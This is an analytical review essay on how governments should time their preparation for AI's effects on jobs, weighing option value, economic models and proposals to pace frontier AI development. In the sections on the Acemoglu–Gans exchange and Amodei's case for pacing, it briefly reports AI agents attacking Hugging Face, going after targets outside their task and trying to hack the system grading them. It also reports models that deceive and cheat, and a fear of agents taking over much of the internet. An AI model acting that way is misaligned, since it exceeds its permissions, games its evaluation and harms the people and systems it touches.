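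Ord wants to act now even though he does not expect transformative AI soon (his median date is 2038). He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, so under his forecast a new one keeps roughly 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have had. He thinks people already working on AI's risks may be neglecting such slow projects, including starting new research fields and organizations.

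But Ord advises governments to hedge by giving somewhat more attention to early dates than the odds alone would justify, because society would be least prepared then. He says society is in a race without knowing whether it is "a sprint or a marathon".

The list of signatories to *We Must Act Now* also suggests that the view is compatible with doubts about AI. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, signed it after years of skepticism about claims that AI would raise productivity, though Lichtenberg reports that recent advances have made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption. Tyler Cowen also signed it, three years after Scott Alexander accused him of the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy.

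### What to do before experts agree

Sarma and colleagues give the most detailed advice to decision-makers, though they offer reasoning more than new data. Large language models drafted most of their text, while the researchers directed, checked and revised it. They compare AGI with the contingencies that defense planners study. Planners may disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they prepare responses anyway. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should likewise ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of asking when AGI will arrive.

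They would begin with measures that are useful however AI develops, such as hiring technical experts, learning to evaluate AI systems and tracking what those systems can do. For other measures, the right time to act depends on the problem. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so security policy should respond to what AI can do, even before it is in wide use. Labor policy can usually wait for observable effects such as layoffs and falling wages.

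That apparent concession to waiting applies only to using a safety net, which Sarma and colleagues distinguish from building one. To hold back extra benefits until unemployment rises, a government must already have the money, retraining places and administrative systems, and these take years to put in place. Senator Wyden's bill follows the same pattern, as its longest benefits would begin only when unemployment reached 8.5 percent. A state could therefore do the slow preparation now and use later evidence to decide when to spend most of the money.

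The review also presents the case against giving early dates too much weight. Money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present problems, and badly designed rules can favor large companies over startups or discourage research whose loss nobody will notice. Sarma and colleagues add that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. This is a weakness in the argument against waiting, because its three premises give a reason to start early but don't show how much to spend or whether a particular measure would work.

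Even starting now will not always be enough. Some leaders of AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues admit that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready by then. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and prioritize measures they can carry out quickly.

The argument allows a short delay. Under the invented odds used earlier, in which disruption comes in 4, 8 or 20 years, a state that waits one year before starting its six-year project is ready in year seven and still has an 80 percent chance of being ready in time, the same as if it had started at once. If a year of study would show which kind of system to build, the state should take the year. Waiting two years would use up its margin, and a state that decided to wait until experts agreed would have no deadline for starting.

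## The view that it is better to learn first and respond later

Noah Smith and Andrew McAfee declined to sign *We Must Act Now*. They object to choosing remedies before anyone knows what AI will do to jobs and incomes. A government that does so could spend money on a problem that never appears, or spoil an outcome that would have been good. Neither thinks AI is unimportant. McAfee has written about technology and work with Erik Brynjolfsson for 15 years and founded a company with him. He would have preferred a stronger word than "may" in the statement's claim that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.

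### Why they did not sign

Smith's first complaint was that the statement named no policies. Its organizers might publish proposals later, and readers would then associate every signer with them. He thought he could guess the proposals, because the statement calls for steering AI toward complementing people. Daron Acemoglu has argued for this for years, and he helped revise the statement before signing it.

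Smith doubts that anyone can steer a technology in this way, because nobody can tell beforehand whether it will replace workers or make them more useful. In 1765 James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of the steam engine, let alone whether it would create more jobs than it destroyed. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted that radiologists would disappear within a few years, but their hiring and pay went up. A panel that chose which AI research to encourage would also be guessing, so it would reward and punish inventors more or less at random. Since employment has held up so far, Smith thinks it may be right to do nothing about AI's effects on the economy, although he wants action on its threats to security.

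Smith's examples show how badly experts can misjudge a technology's effect on jobs. But if the effects are that hard to predict, a few years without disruption are weak evidence that it won't come later. His argument undermines confidence in both doing nothing and intervening.

McAfee (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, objects to "upstream governance", his term for creating rules and institutions before anyone knows what they will have to deal with. AI's effects might be modest, existing institutions might cope, and some of the new measures might be bad ideas. He recalls the 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause their largest AI experiments, and wonders how many of its signatories still think a pause would have been wise. He also doubts that AI will transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030.

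McAfee then edited the statement into one he could support. In his version, he warns that AI's benefits and shocks "might come quickly" and asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to understand the economics of AI and build the capabilities needed to respond "quickly and effectively". He leaves out guardrails and steering but keeps the words "must act now", so he is still calling for action. He does not list the capabilities he wants, so Smith's complaint about vagueness could also apply to his letter.

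The blog post *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* adds an example of early action with an unwanted result. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016 to protect consumers, but the regulation increased market concentration, even though experts understood online marketing far better then than anyone understands AI now. The post also describes how commentators went within a few weeks from expecting Anthropic to dominate the AI industry indefinitely to expecting freely available models to win. Rules written while one of these views is popular may not be suitable once opinion changes. However, the rise in market concentration does not show that the European regulation did more harm than good, or that a later one would have been better.

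Most of these objections are about attempts to shape AI, and they are much weaker against attempts to prepare for it. A state that replaces the computer system for its benefits doesn't restrict developers. It also doesn't need to know whether AI will replace paralegals or help them, because the new system can pay people promptly regardless of why they lost their jobs. The objections still matter when a preparation has to fit a particular kind of disruption. For example, a retraining program can teach skills that AI is about to acquire.

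### Whether institutions can respond in time

The obvious objection to McAfee, which two readers raised in comments on his article, is that governments may not be able to respond quickly. One wrote that responding later assumes institutions can still catch up with a system that moves faster than they can understand or legislate. The other pointed out that these institutions are Congress and the president, who in the reader's view have done nothing about social media's harms to children in well over a decade.

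These are only opinions, but the audit of state unemployment systems gives them some support, since the two states that had finished replacing their computers took about six years each. The Nobel laureate economist Roger Myerson, like McAfee, wants to understand AI's effects, but he warns in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that society might discover AI's potential for harm "only after it is too late to avert".

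McAfee could answer that a government too slow to respond well is probably also too clumsy to plan well. It may plan badly, but slowness does much less damage to a project that starts early. A government also has to build the ability to respond quickly before it needs it, because hiring analysts, collecting data and giving agencies the authority to act all take time. McAfee's own proposal therefore has to begin before the evidence is in.

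### The Collingridge dilemma

Smith and his critics each describe half of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change its course easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms, laws and habits depend on it, and changing its course is difficult and expensive.

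Watt's ignorance in 1765 illustrates the early half of Collingridge's dilemma. The economist Joshua Gans describes the later half, without naming Collingridge, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He explains that when a technology's harms emerge, its dominant design may have advanced so far that switching to a safer one is no longer practical. He cites research on nuclear power, where military requirements shaped the early choice of designs and the industry kept to them, even though other criteria might have favored safer and more efficient ones.

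Gans suggests that governments should fund several different approaches to AI, including ones that the market neglects. If the dominant approach then proved harmful, regulators would have an alternative to promote. This eases the dilemma because nobody has to predict which harm will occur. However, the public might pay for alternatives it never needs.

The dilemma is mainly a problem for attempts to steer how AI is used. As AI spreads through law firms and insurers, the state has less time to build computer systems for paying benefits, but those systems don't become harder to build. However, a regulator who wants insurers to use AI alongside their clerks will find this much harder to arrange once the insurers have dismissed the clerks and reorganized their offices.

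### What waiting is worth

Economists have a precise way to describe the benefit of learning first, which Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their example, someone must choose whether to develop a piece of wild land now or wait and decide later. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how much people will value the wilderness in the future.

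Suppose that developing the land would bring a future benefit of 60. The wilderness will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal odds, so on average it is worth 50. Someone who has to choose today and looks only at these averages will develop the land and expect 60. Someone who can wait until the wilderness's value is clear will preserve the land if it is worth 100 and develop it if it is worth nothing. Half the time this brings 100 and half the time 60, an average of 80. The extra 20 is the option value:

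**option value = average result of choosing after learning − best average result of choosing now**

Whether to wait also depends on what the delay costs. If developing the land today would earn more than 20 in the meantime, waiting would be a mistake.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business. Pindyck noted in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that companies usually cannot recover the money they invest, but they can often delay investing until they know more about prices and costs. A firm that waits a year before building a factory gives up a year of sales but avoids owning a useless factory if the price of its product falls in the meantime. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proved that his and Arrow's option value is formally equivalent to Dixit and Pindyck's.

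Fisher stresses that the option to postpone a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting. If nothing new comes to light, the choice later is the same as the choice now, and the delay was useless. Waiting for experts to agree about AI therefore has little option value if their disagreement lasts until disruption is under way, as Sarma and colleagues warned it might. There is more option value in waiting for the result of a particular study, or for a first group of insurers to report what happened to their clerks.

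Waiting also gains little if the decision is easy to undo. Congress can let a temporary rise in benefits expire, so it loses less by acting too soon than a state that spends money it cannot recover on a computer system designed for the wrong problem.

Option value can also favor acting early. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". A power company that installs pollution filters cannot recover their cost if the pollution proves fairly harmless, which is a reason to wait. But pollution may accumulate for decades, and nobody can quickly remove it if it proves worse than expected. This is a reason to act before the harm is certain.

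Preparing for AI too early and preparing too late both carry risks. If the state builds a benefits system for laid-off workers and few layoffs follow, it will have wasted money because AI did less harm than feared. If it waits and mass layoffs come early, some families will lose their homes before benefits arrive, and some older clerks will never find comparable work. The state can pay the missing benefits later, but it can't undo those losses. Anyone who cites option value as a reason to wait therefore has to compare the money society might waste by preparing with the harm it might be unable to repair if it waits.

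### How likely a surprise has to be

A hypothetical example shows how these two risks trade off. Suppose a preparation costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100. With probability *p*, disruption comes before anyone has learned anything useful, and a government that waited loses the full 100. Otherwise, the government learns in time whether it needs the preparation. It needs it in half of those cases, so it pays 5 on average.

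Acting now costs 10 whatever happens. Waiting costs 100*p* + 5(1 − *p*), which is 5 + 95*p*. Acting now is therefore cheaper once *p* exceeds 5/95, or about 5 percent. If the preparation costs 60 instead, waiting costs 100*p* + 30(1 − *p*), and acting now is cheaper only once *p* exceeds 30/70, or about 43 percent.

| | Preparation costs 10 | Preparation costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting now | 10 | 60 |
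| Cost of waiting if disruption comes first | 100 | 100 |
| Average cost of waiting if evidence comes first | 5 | 30 |
| **Acting now is cheaper if *p* is above** | **about 5%** | **about 43%** |

A government that sees a 20 percent chance of being caught unprepared should make cheap preparations now and delay expensive ones. People who agree completely about AI can disagree about whether to act because they have different preparations in mind.

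Under the same forecast, *p* is much higher for slow preparations than for fast ones, because a warning has to leave enough time to finish them. The hardest case is a preparation that is both slow and expensive, because the expense is a reason to wait and the long lead time is a reason to start early.

The result changes considerably if early measures might miss their target, as Smith worries. Suppose that a preparation made today has only a 50 percent chance of suiting the disruption that comes, and that a government with enough warning can pay again to replace an unsuitable one. For the preparation that costs 10, the threshold rises from about 5 percent to about 16 percent. For the one that costs 60, acting now is never worthwhile, because even if disruption were certain to come first, the government would spend 60 to prevent an average loss of 50. The case for learning first is therefore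 strongest for expensive measures that must fit a particular future.

McAfee's proposal also fits into this calculation, because the ability to respond quickly lowers *p*: more warnings then come early enough. If it cut *p* from 20 to 5 percent, the cost of delaying the expensive preparation would fall from 44 to 33.5. A government should therefore be willing to pay up to 10.5 for that ability, though it would have to buy it in advance.

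### Why a wider range of speeds can mean more harm

AI could change the economy faster or more slowly than expected. If harm grows faster than speed, the bad surprises outweigh the good ones. For example, suppose harm equals speed squared. If the speed is certain to be 2, the harm is 4. If the speed is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the average speed is still 2, but the harm is either 1 or 9, which averages 5. If the speed is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the average speed is again 2, but the average harm is 8. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which Fisher also uses to prove that option value is never negative.

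Harm may well grow this way when people depend on systems of limited capacity. A benefits office can process a steady flow of claims with little delay, but if claims suddenly triple, many people may wait months for money. Local employers can hire a few dismissed clerks each month more easily than hundreds at once. Pindyck describes a similar pattern in pollution, where the damage can be barely noticeable at low levels and severe beyond a threshold that nobody can locate in advance.

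But nobody has measured how the harm from AI depends on its speed. Harm might grow more slowly than speed at some speeds, for example if most of the damage to a town comes from the first office that closes. A wider range of speeds with the same average would then lower the expected harm. If harm rose in proportion to speed, the wider range would make no difference.

Forecasts usually give dates or durations, which obscure a similar effect. Suppose a million office jobs will disappear over 10 years, or 100,000 a year. If the process is instead equally likely to take 5 years or 15, the average duration is still 10 years, but the yearly losses are either 200,000 or about 67,000, which average roughly 133,000. Uncertainty spread evenly around 10 years therefore raises the expected rate of loss, even before one assumes anything about how harm grows.

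This weakens the inference that expert disagreement is reassuring, but it does not establish how much to prepare. Pindyck shows that the same arithmetic can favor doing less, because the cost of a policy may also grow faster than its size. If a program is equally likely to cost nothing or four times the estimate, its average cost is twice the estimate, which is a reason to choose a smaller program. Pindyck also warns against confusing the possibility of catastrophe with uncertainty itself. A newly discovered chance of disaster raises the expected harm whether or not harm grows faster than speed.

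### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

Economists have built formal models of learning about AI's harms, but these are about how fast society should adopt AI, while Smith and McAfee are concerned with which policies to introduce. The models are still useful here because they show when society learns more about the harms as time passes and when it doesn't.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, in which case a "disaster" eventually strikes. The paper's examples of such harm include mass unemployment, disinformation and cyberattacks. Some industries that have switched by then cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster slightly raises confidence that the technology is safe, so society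 should start with the industries where the possible damage is smallest and expand as that confidence grows.

In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster begins at 20 percent. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. When it does, half of the industries using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage in each is between one and five times what the industry produces. Under these assumptions, society should take about 40 years to fully adopt a technology that raises economic growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if the technology raises growth to 3.8 percent.

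In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. They assume that more capable technology also does more damage in a disaster, so fast improvement increases the possible harm. Fast growth also makes the future so valuable that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. When the possible damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt it sooner.

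The delays are long largely because society learns slowly in the model. With these numbers, 20 years without a disaster lower the estimated chance of one only from 20 percent to about 8 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman call their paper a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting it.

The model only partly supports the idea that uncertainty slows adoption. Even private firms hold back somewhat, because they don't want to be stuck with a harmful technology. But they consider only the damage they would suffer themselves, so they adopt too fast. An insurer, for example, saves money by dismissing its clerks and bears little of the harm to them. Adoption slows to the pace that is best in the model only if a government taxes the technology or keeps it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

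Gans's 2024 paper changes one of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions, that society can learn about AI's harms simply by waiting, as if researchers could discover them in a laboratory. In his main model, people learn only by using AI, and wider use makes them more likely to notice if it is harmful. This seems more realistic for jobs. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, lists the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

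A simple case, again with invented numbers, shows what follows. An AI tool brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 35 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 in each period. A government that could learn nothing would reject the tool, because it would lose 0.05 per period on average. If the government can learn from use, the total expected result depends on how widely people adopt the tool at first and whether they can later abandon it:

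| Use in the first period | People can abandon the tool | People cannot abandon the tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the economy | +0.275 | +0.10 |
| Whole economy | +0.60 | −0.10 |

If people can abandon the tool, using it everywhere is best, because any harm is certain to show and they can then stop. If they can't, using it everywhere leads to a loss, but starting with half the economy is better than not trying it at all. The chance to learn from use therefore makes a doubtful government more willing to try the tool. When adoption is permanent, that chance also makes a confident government more careful, because a partial trial may reveal harm before everyone is committed.

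AI's effects on jobs probably fall between these two columns. An insurer can cancel its AI subscription, but it may not be able to rehire the clerks who knew its procedures. This is a reason to run trials at some insurers rather than have all of them delay or rush, provided that someone collects the results. The advice to wait and see is also weaker if AI's effects appear only through use, because a society that holds back would learn little while it waits.

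Neither model accounts for how long a government takes to build what it needs to respond, so both leave out much of what makes preparation difficult. In Gans's model, the government notices a problem in the first period and has solved it by the second. A real government might notice clerks losing their jobs in one year and, five years later, still be replacing the computers it needs to respond.

Gans treats preparing for harm in advance as insurance. He mentions spending on social security, education, computer security and tools against misinformation, which would limit the damage if AI went wrong. He also discusses a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for private regulators that governments would license and judge by results, and which might respond faster than public agencies. He finds that the more a society invests in limiting harm, the less it needs to learn, whether by adopting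 AI faster or by waiting. For example, a good benefits system would make it less important to know beforehand how many clerks will lose their jobs. Gans departs here from a strict rule of learning first, because preparation can partly replace knowledge.

### The Acemoglu–Gans exchange

Acemoglu and Gans argued about this again in October 2026, when Acemoglu posted daily questions about AI on Twitter. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects those questions with Gans's answers.

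Acemoglu first asked whether the danger is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". He suspects that developers are training AI systems to meet targets that nobody can specify completely, and that the systems then meet them in ways nobody authorized. Gans mentions AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the sort of case Acemoglu has in mind. As Gans describes it, Acemoglu's solution is for society to confine the use of AI to safe areas and treat it more like a man-made pathogen than an everyday tool.

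Gans calls this "anti-experimentation". He argues that if governments had taken this approach from the start, most people would never have used AI, and only a few organizations would have been allowed to experiment with it. He admits he is biased, because he thinks such rules would have blocked his own startup. He accepts that the risks are real but is optimistic that society can deal with them as they appear, because it has learned to live with people and "all their distortions".

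That comparison also suggests that responding later requires institutions set up in advance. Societies manage people's faults with courts, police, professional licenses and employers' rules, most of which already exist when someone misbehaves. A flaw in a popular AI model can also appear at thousands of firms on the same day, whereas a dishonest clerk does damage at one insurer. Gans's own model implies that early, wide use is a good way to learn only where people can undo the consequences. A company can correct a badly drafted letter, but it can't recall customer records that an AI agent has leaked. Gans's approach therefore suits much office work, and Acemoglu's walls make more sense for agents with access to sensitive systems.

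In the exchange, Acemoglu also answered Smith's question about who would steer AI. He wrote that if AI is even half as important as people say, democratic institutions should decide its direction, and he considers it dangerous to rely too much on experts. Democratic institutions would give the decisions more legitimacy than a panel could. But voters can't foresee AI's effects on jobs any better than Watt could foresee those of steam, and democratic decisions of this size usually take years.

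## The view that time has to be made by slowing AI development

If democratic decisions take years and AI keeps improving in the meantime, institutions have to speed up or AI has to slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described this mismatch in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. In September 2026 he called on AI developers to slow down.

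People who take this view want developers or governments to make time for society to prepare, because they don't think expert disagreement provides any. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, since none exist yet, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Even someone who doubts that a slowdown will be necessary may want to have that option.

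### Slowing training, release and use at work

Developers can put off training new models. Nobody can steal, misuse or lose control of a model that hasn't been trained, so the delay gives researchers time to study existing models. It gives insurance clerks much less time, because their employers can keep replacing them with today's models.

Developers can also train a model on schedule but release it later. This gives hospitals, for example, time to fix their software before attackers can use the model to find flaws in it. But the developer may already be using the model to build its successor. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a proposal by annawang (2026) on the forum LessWrong, would delay that use too. A company would have to register each version of a model with an auditor and then use it only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps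 10 at first and 90 later. The proposal does not delay training, partly because delaying it creates an "overhang": researchers keep finding better methods, and the next training run can use all of them at once.

Governments and employers can slow the use of AI at work, for instance through the tax on adoption that Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports. Slower adoption directly helps clerks and the offices that would pay their benefits, and can work even while models keep improving. But it does nothing about a model that escapes control inside a laboratory. It may matter most in countries that don't build leading models. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) consider wider adoption and its consequences a more immediate concern for India than the speed of the most advanced developers.

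### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

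Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Studying the risks of advanced AI on the weak models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now learn from them. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers spent it on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). He adds that the public would have more time to discuss how to use AI.

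Amodei's plan had three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately.

Amodei lists economic disruption among AI's risks, but both of his reasons for slowing down concern control over AI systems. The Economist had reported in January that Demis Hassabis supported a slowdown. His reason was closer to the argument about jobs, because he wanted society to have time to adapt. Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Hassabis also backed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, though "more cautiously" than Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI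 did.

On November 30 Amodei announced further steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

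As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that an agency could extend. But he opposes stopping AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

### How much time these steps gain

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated the effect of each measure with its model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median results:

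| Measure | What it postpones | Median time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using new models in research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

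In the group's model, a six-week delay to pretraining causes an overall delay of only 2 or 3 days, largely because the group assumed that the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. Researchers could spend those weeks improving their methods and existing models, so the postponed run could start from a better position. This is the overhang that annawang warned about. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the overall delay.

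Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long may erase a good part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and still give everyone else almost no extra time to prepare.

The waiting periods gain more time because they apply to every new model, so their effects build up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for, because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

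These figures come from a single model with wide ranges around its medians. The model assumes that AI will greatly accelerate its own development, which Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute. If AI contributes less to research than assumed, keeping new AI models out of research for two months would also slow progress less. The results for waiting periods are also optimistic because they assume that developers follow the rule for every small improvement, starting in January 2027 for the longer wait.

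Even five months is only about 7 percent of the six years a state may need to replace its benefits computers. The mathematician Olle Häggström had likened AI development to driving a car at 90 kilometers per hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants to stop the car, while Amodei, in his comparison, proposed slowing to 50. After the November announcement, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

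### Lost benefits

Opposition to pacing formed quickly. President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, and TIME published Kumar's *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026) before the end of September.

Any delay to useful AI does some harm. If AI speeds up medical research, some patients will die because slowing it down made a treatment arrive a year late. Amodei is well aware of this, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

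wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears a much larger loss. On this argument, AI has advanced so quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and they may not return once the momentum is gone. A pause would then probably turn into an "AI winter", a long collapse in funding, and humanity might never develop superintelligence at all.

Supporters of pacing answer that recklessness could delay AI development more than caution would. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums this up as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". John Thornhill similarly warns in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) that a disaster could provoke public fury and excessive regulation. This is a good reason to prevent disasters, but it doesn't show that a particular delay would prevent one.

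The harm from a delay also depends on its length. If Anthropic's six weeks postpone new capabilities by 2 or 3 days, they probably postpone new medicines by little more. A long pause would postpone them further, and wolajacy's worry about investors applies mainly to a pause of that kind. So far, calls for a slowdown have not deterred investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record two months after Amodei's first essay, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But those investors had bought shares in a company that was talking about slowing down, which is easier to accept than a halt.

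### Rivals who keep going

An insurer that wants to replace its clerks will buy whichever suitable model is available first. If Anthropic waits and OpenAI doesn't, the clerks gain little or nothing. The same is true between countries, and Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases.

He argues that this lead is long enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States can restrain China by other means, such as limits on chip exports (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also wants to cooperate with China on safety, and the two countries have taken a first step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Restraining China and cooperating with it conflict to some extent, since a government under export controls has reason to doubt the motives of those proposing a joint slowdown. China has called the pacing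 proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States could stay ahead by itself. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an international slowdown, and then negotiate one. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. His plan could create enough time for slow preparations, but it depends on an international agreement that does not exist.

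### Antitrust and who sets the pace

Companies could avoid losing ground to each other by slowing down together, but competition law may forbid it. On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, hoping to represent subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement, largely on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and the other three publicly endorsed it. They also say that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

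The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing its own work for safety's sake, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to make them possible.

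Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, would not leave the decision to the industry even if that were legal. He agrees that a race for market share is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A law that binds every developer would address both Karpf's and the plaintiffs' objections better than a private agreement could. It would also return the decision to the institutions Amodei compared to Treebeard. A company can delay its own training immediately, but the measures that would gain more time depend on legislation or a treaty, which may take years.

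### What has to happen during a delay

Slowing AI adds a term to the lead-time condition:

**delay before starting + lead time < time until disruption + time gained**

The state that waits three years to begin its six-year project is ready in year nine. If mass layoffs would otherwise come in year eight, a slowdown that postpones them by 18 months lets the state finish in time. Under the odds used earlier, its chance of being ready rises from 40 to 80 percent. But if legislators relax when they hear about the slowdown and start another 18 months later, the state is not ready until halfway through year eleven, a year after the layoffs, and its chance falls back to 40 percent. A delay therefore helps slow preparations only if somebody has already fixed a starting date and keeps to it.

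The example also assumes that slower development postpones layoffs by the same amount. That assumption is wrong if firms can use existing models to replace many clerks. Governments would then have to slow the adoption of AI or start preparing sooner.

Amodei's answer on how to use extra time is most convincing for AI companies, which already have the people, the models to study and the first tasks. Outsiders still need a way to check that the work gets done. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Evaluators working inside the company could find out whether that was the case.

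A fixed delay also ends whether or not the work is finished. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause that lasts until alignment and security are much better. Amodei proposes a narrower measure that would let the government block models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but expects disputes over how that power is used, because the science of risk assessment is still immature.

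A similar condition for jobs would be easier to check, because an auditor can test whether a state's computer system could pay three times the usual number of benefit claims on time. But few people would agree to delay every new AI model until a state such as Ohio had replaced its benefits system, so the state cannot count on a slowdown lasting until the new system is ready.

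## What experts disagree about, and what it implies about the time available

All four views depend on some estimate of when AI might disrupt work, so it matters what the experts disagree about. If they disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, a government can learn who was right by tracking its progress, but if the disagreement is mainly about what capable AI will do to jobs, the government may not find out until the jobs are disappearing.

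In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about the two things separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts at companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public, and 38 superforecasters, whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. Participants spent eight hours on the questions on average. Few of the invited economists took part, and those who did were younger and more often European than the rest, so the researchers gave some answers more weight to compensate.

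### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents first forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, taking everything they believed into account. They then repeated the forecasts for three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
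- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers.

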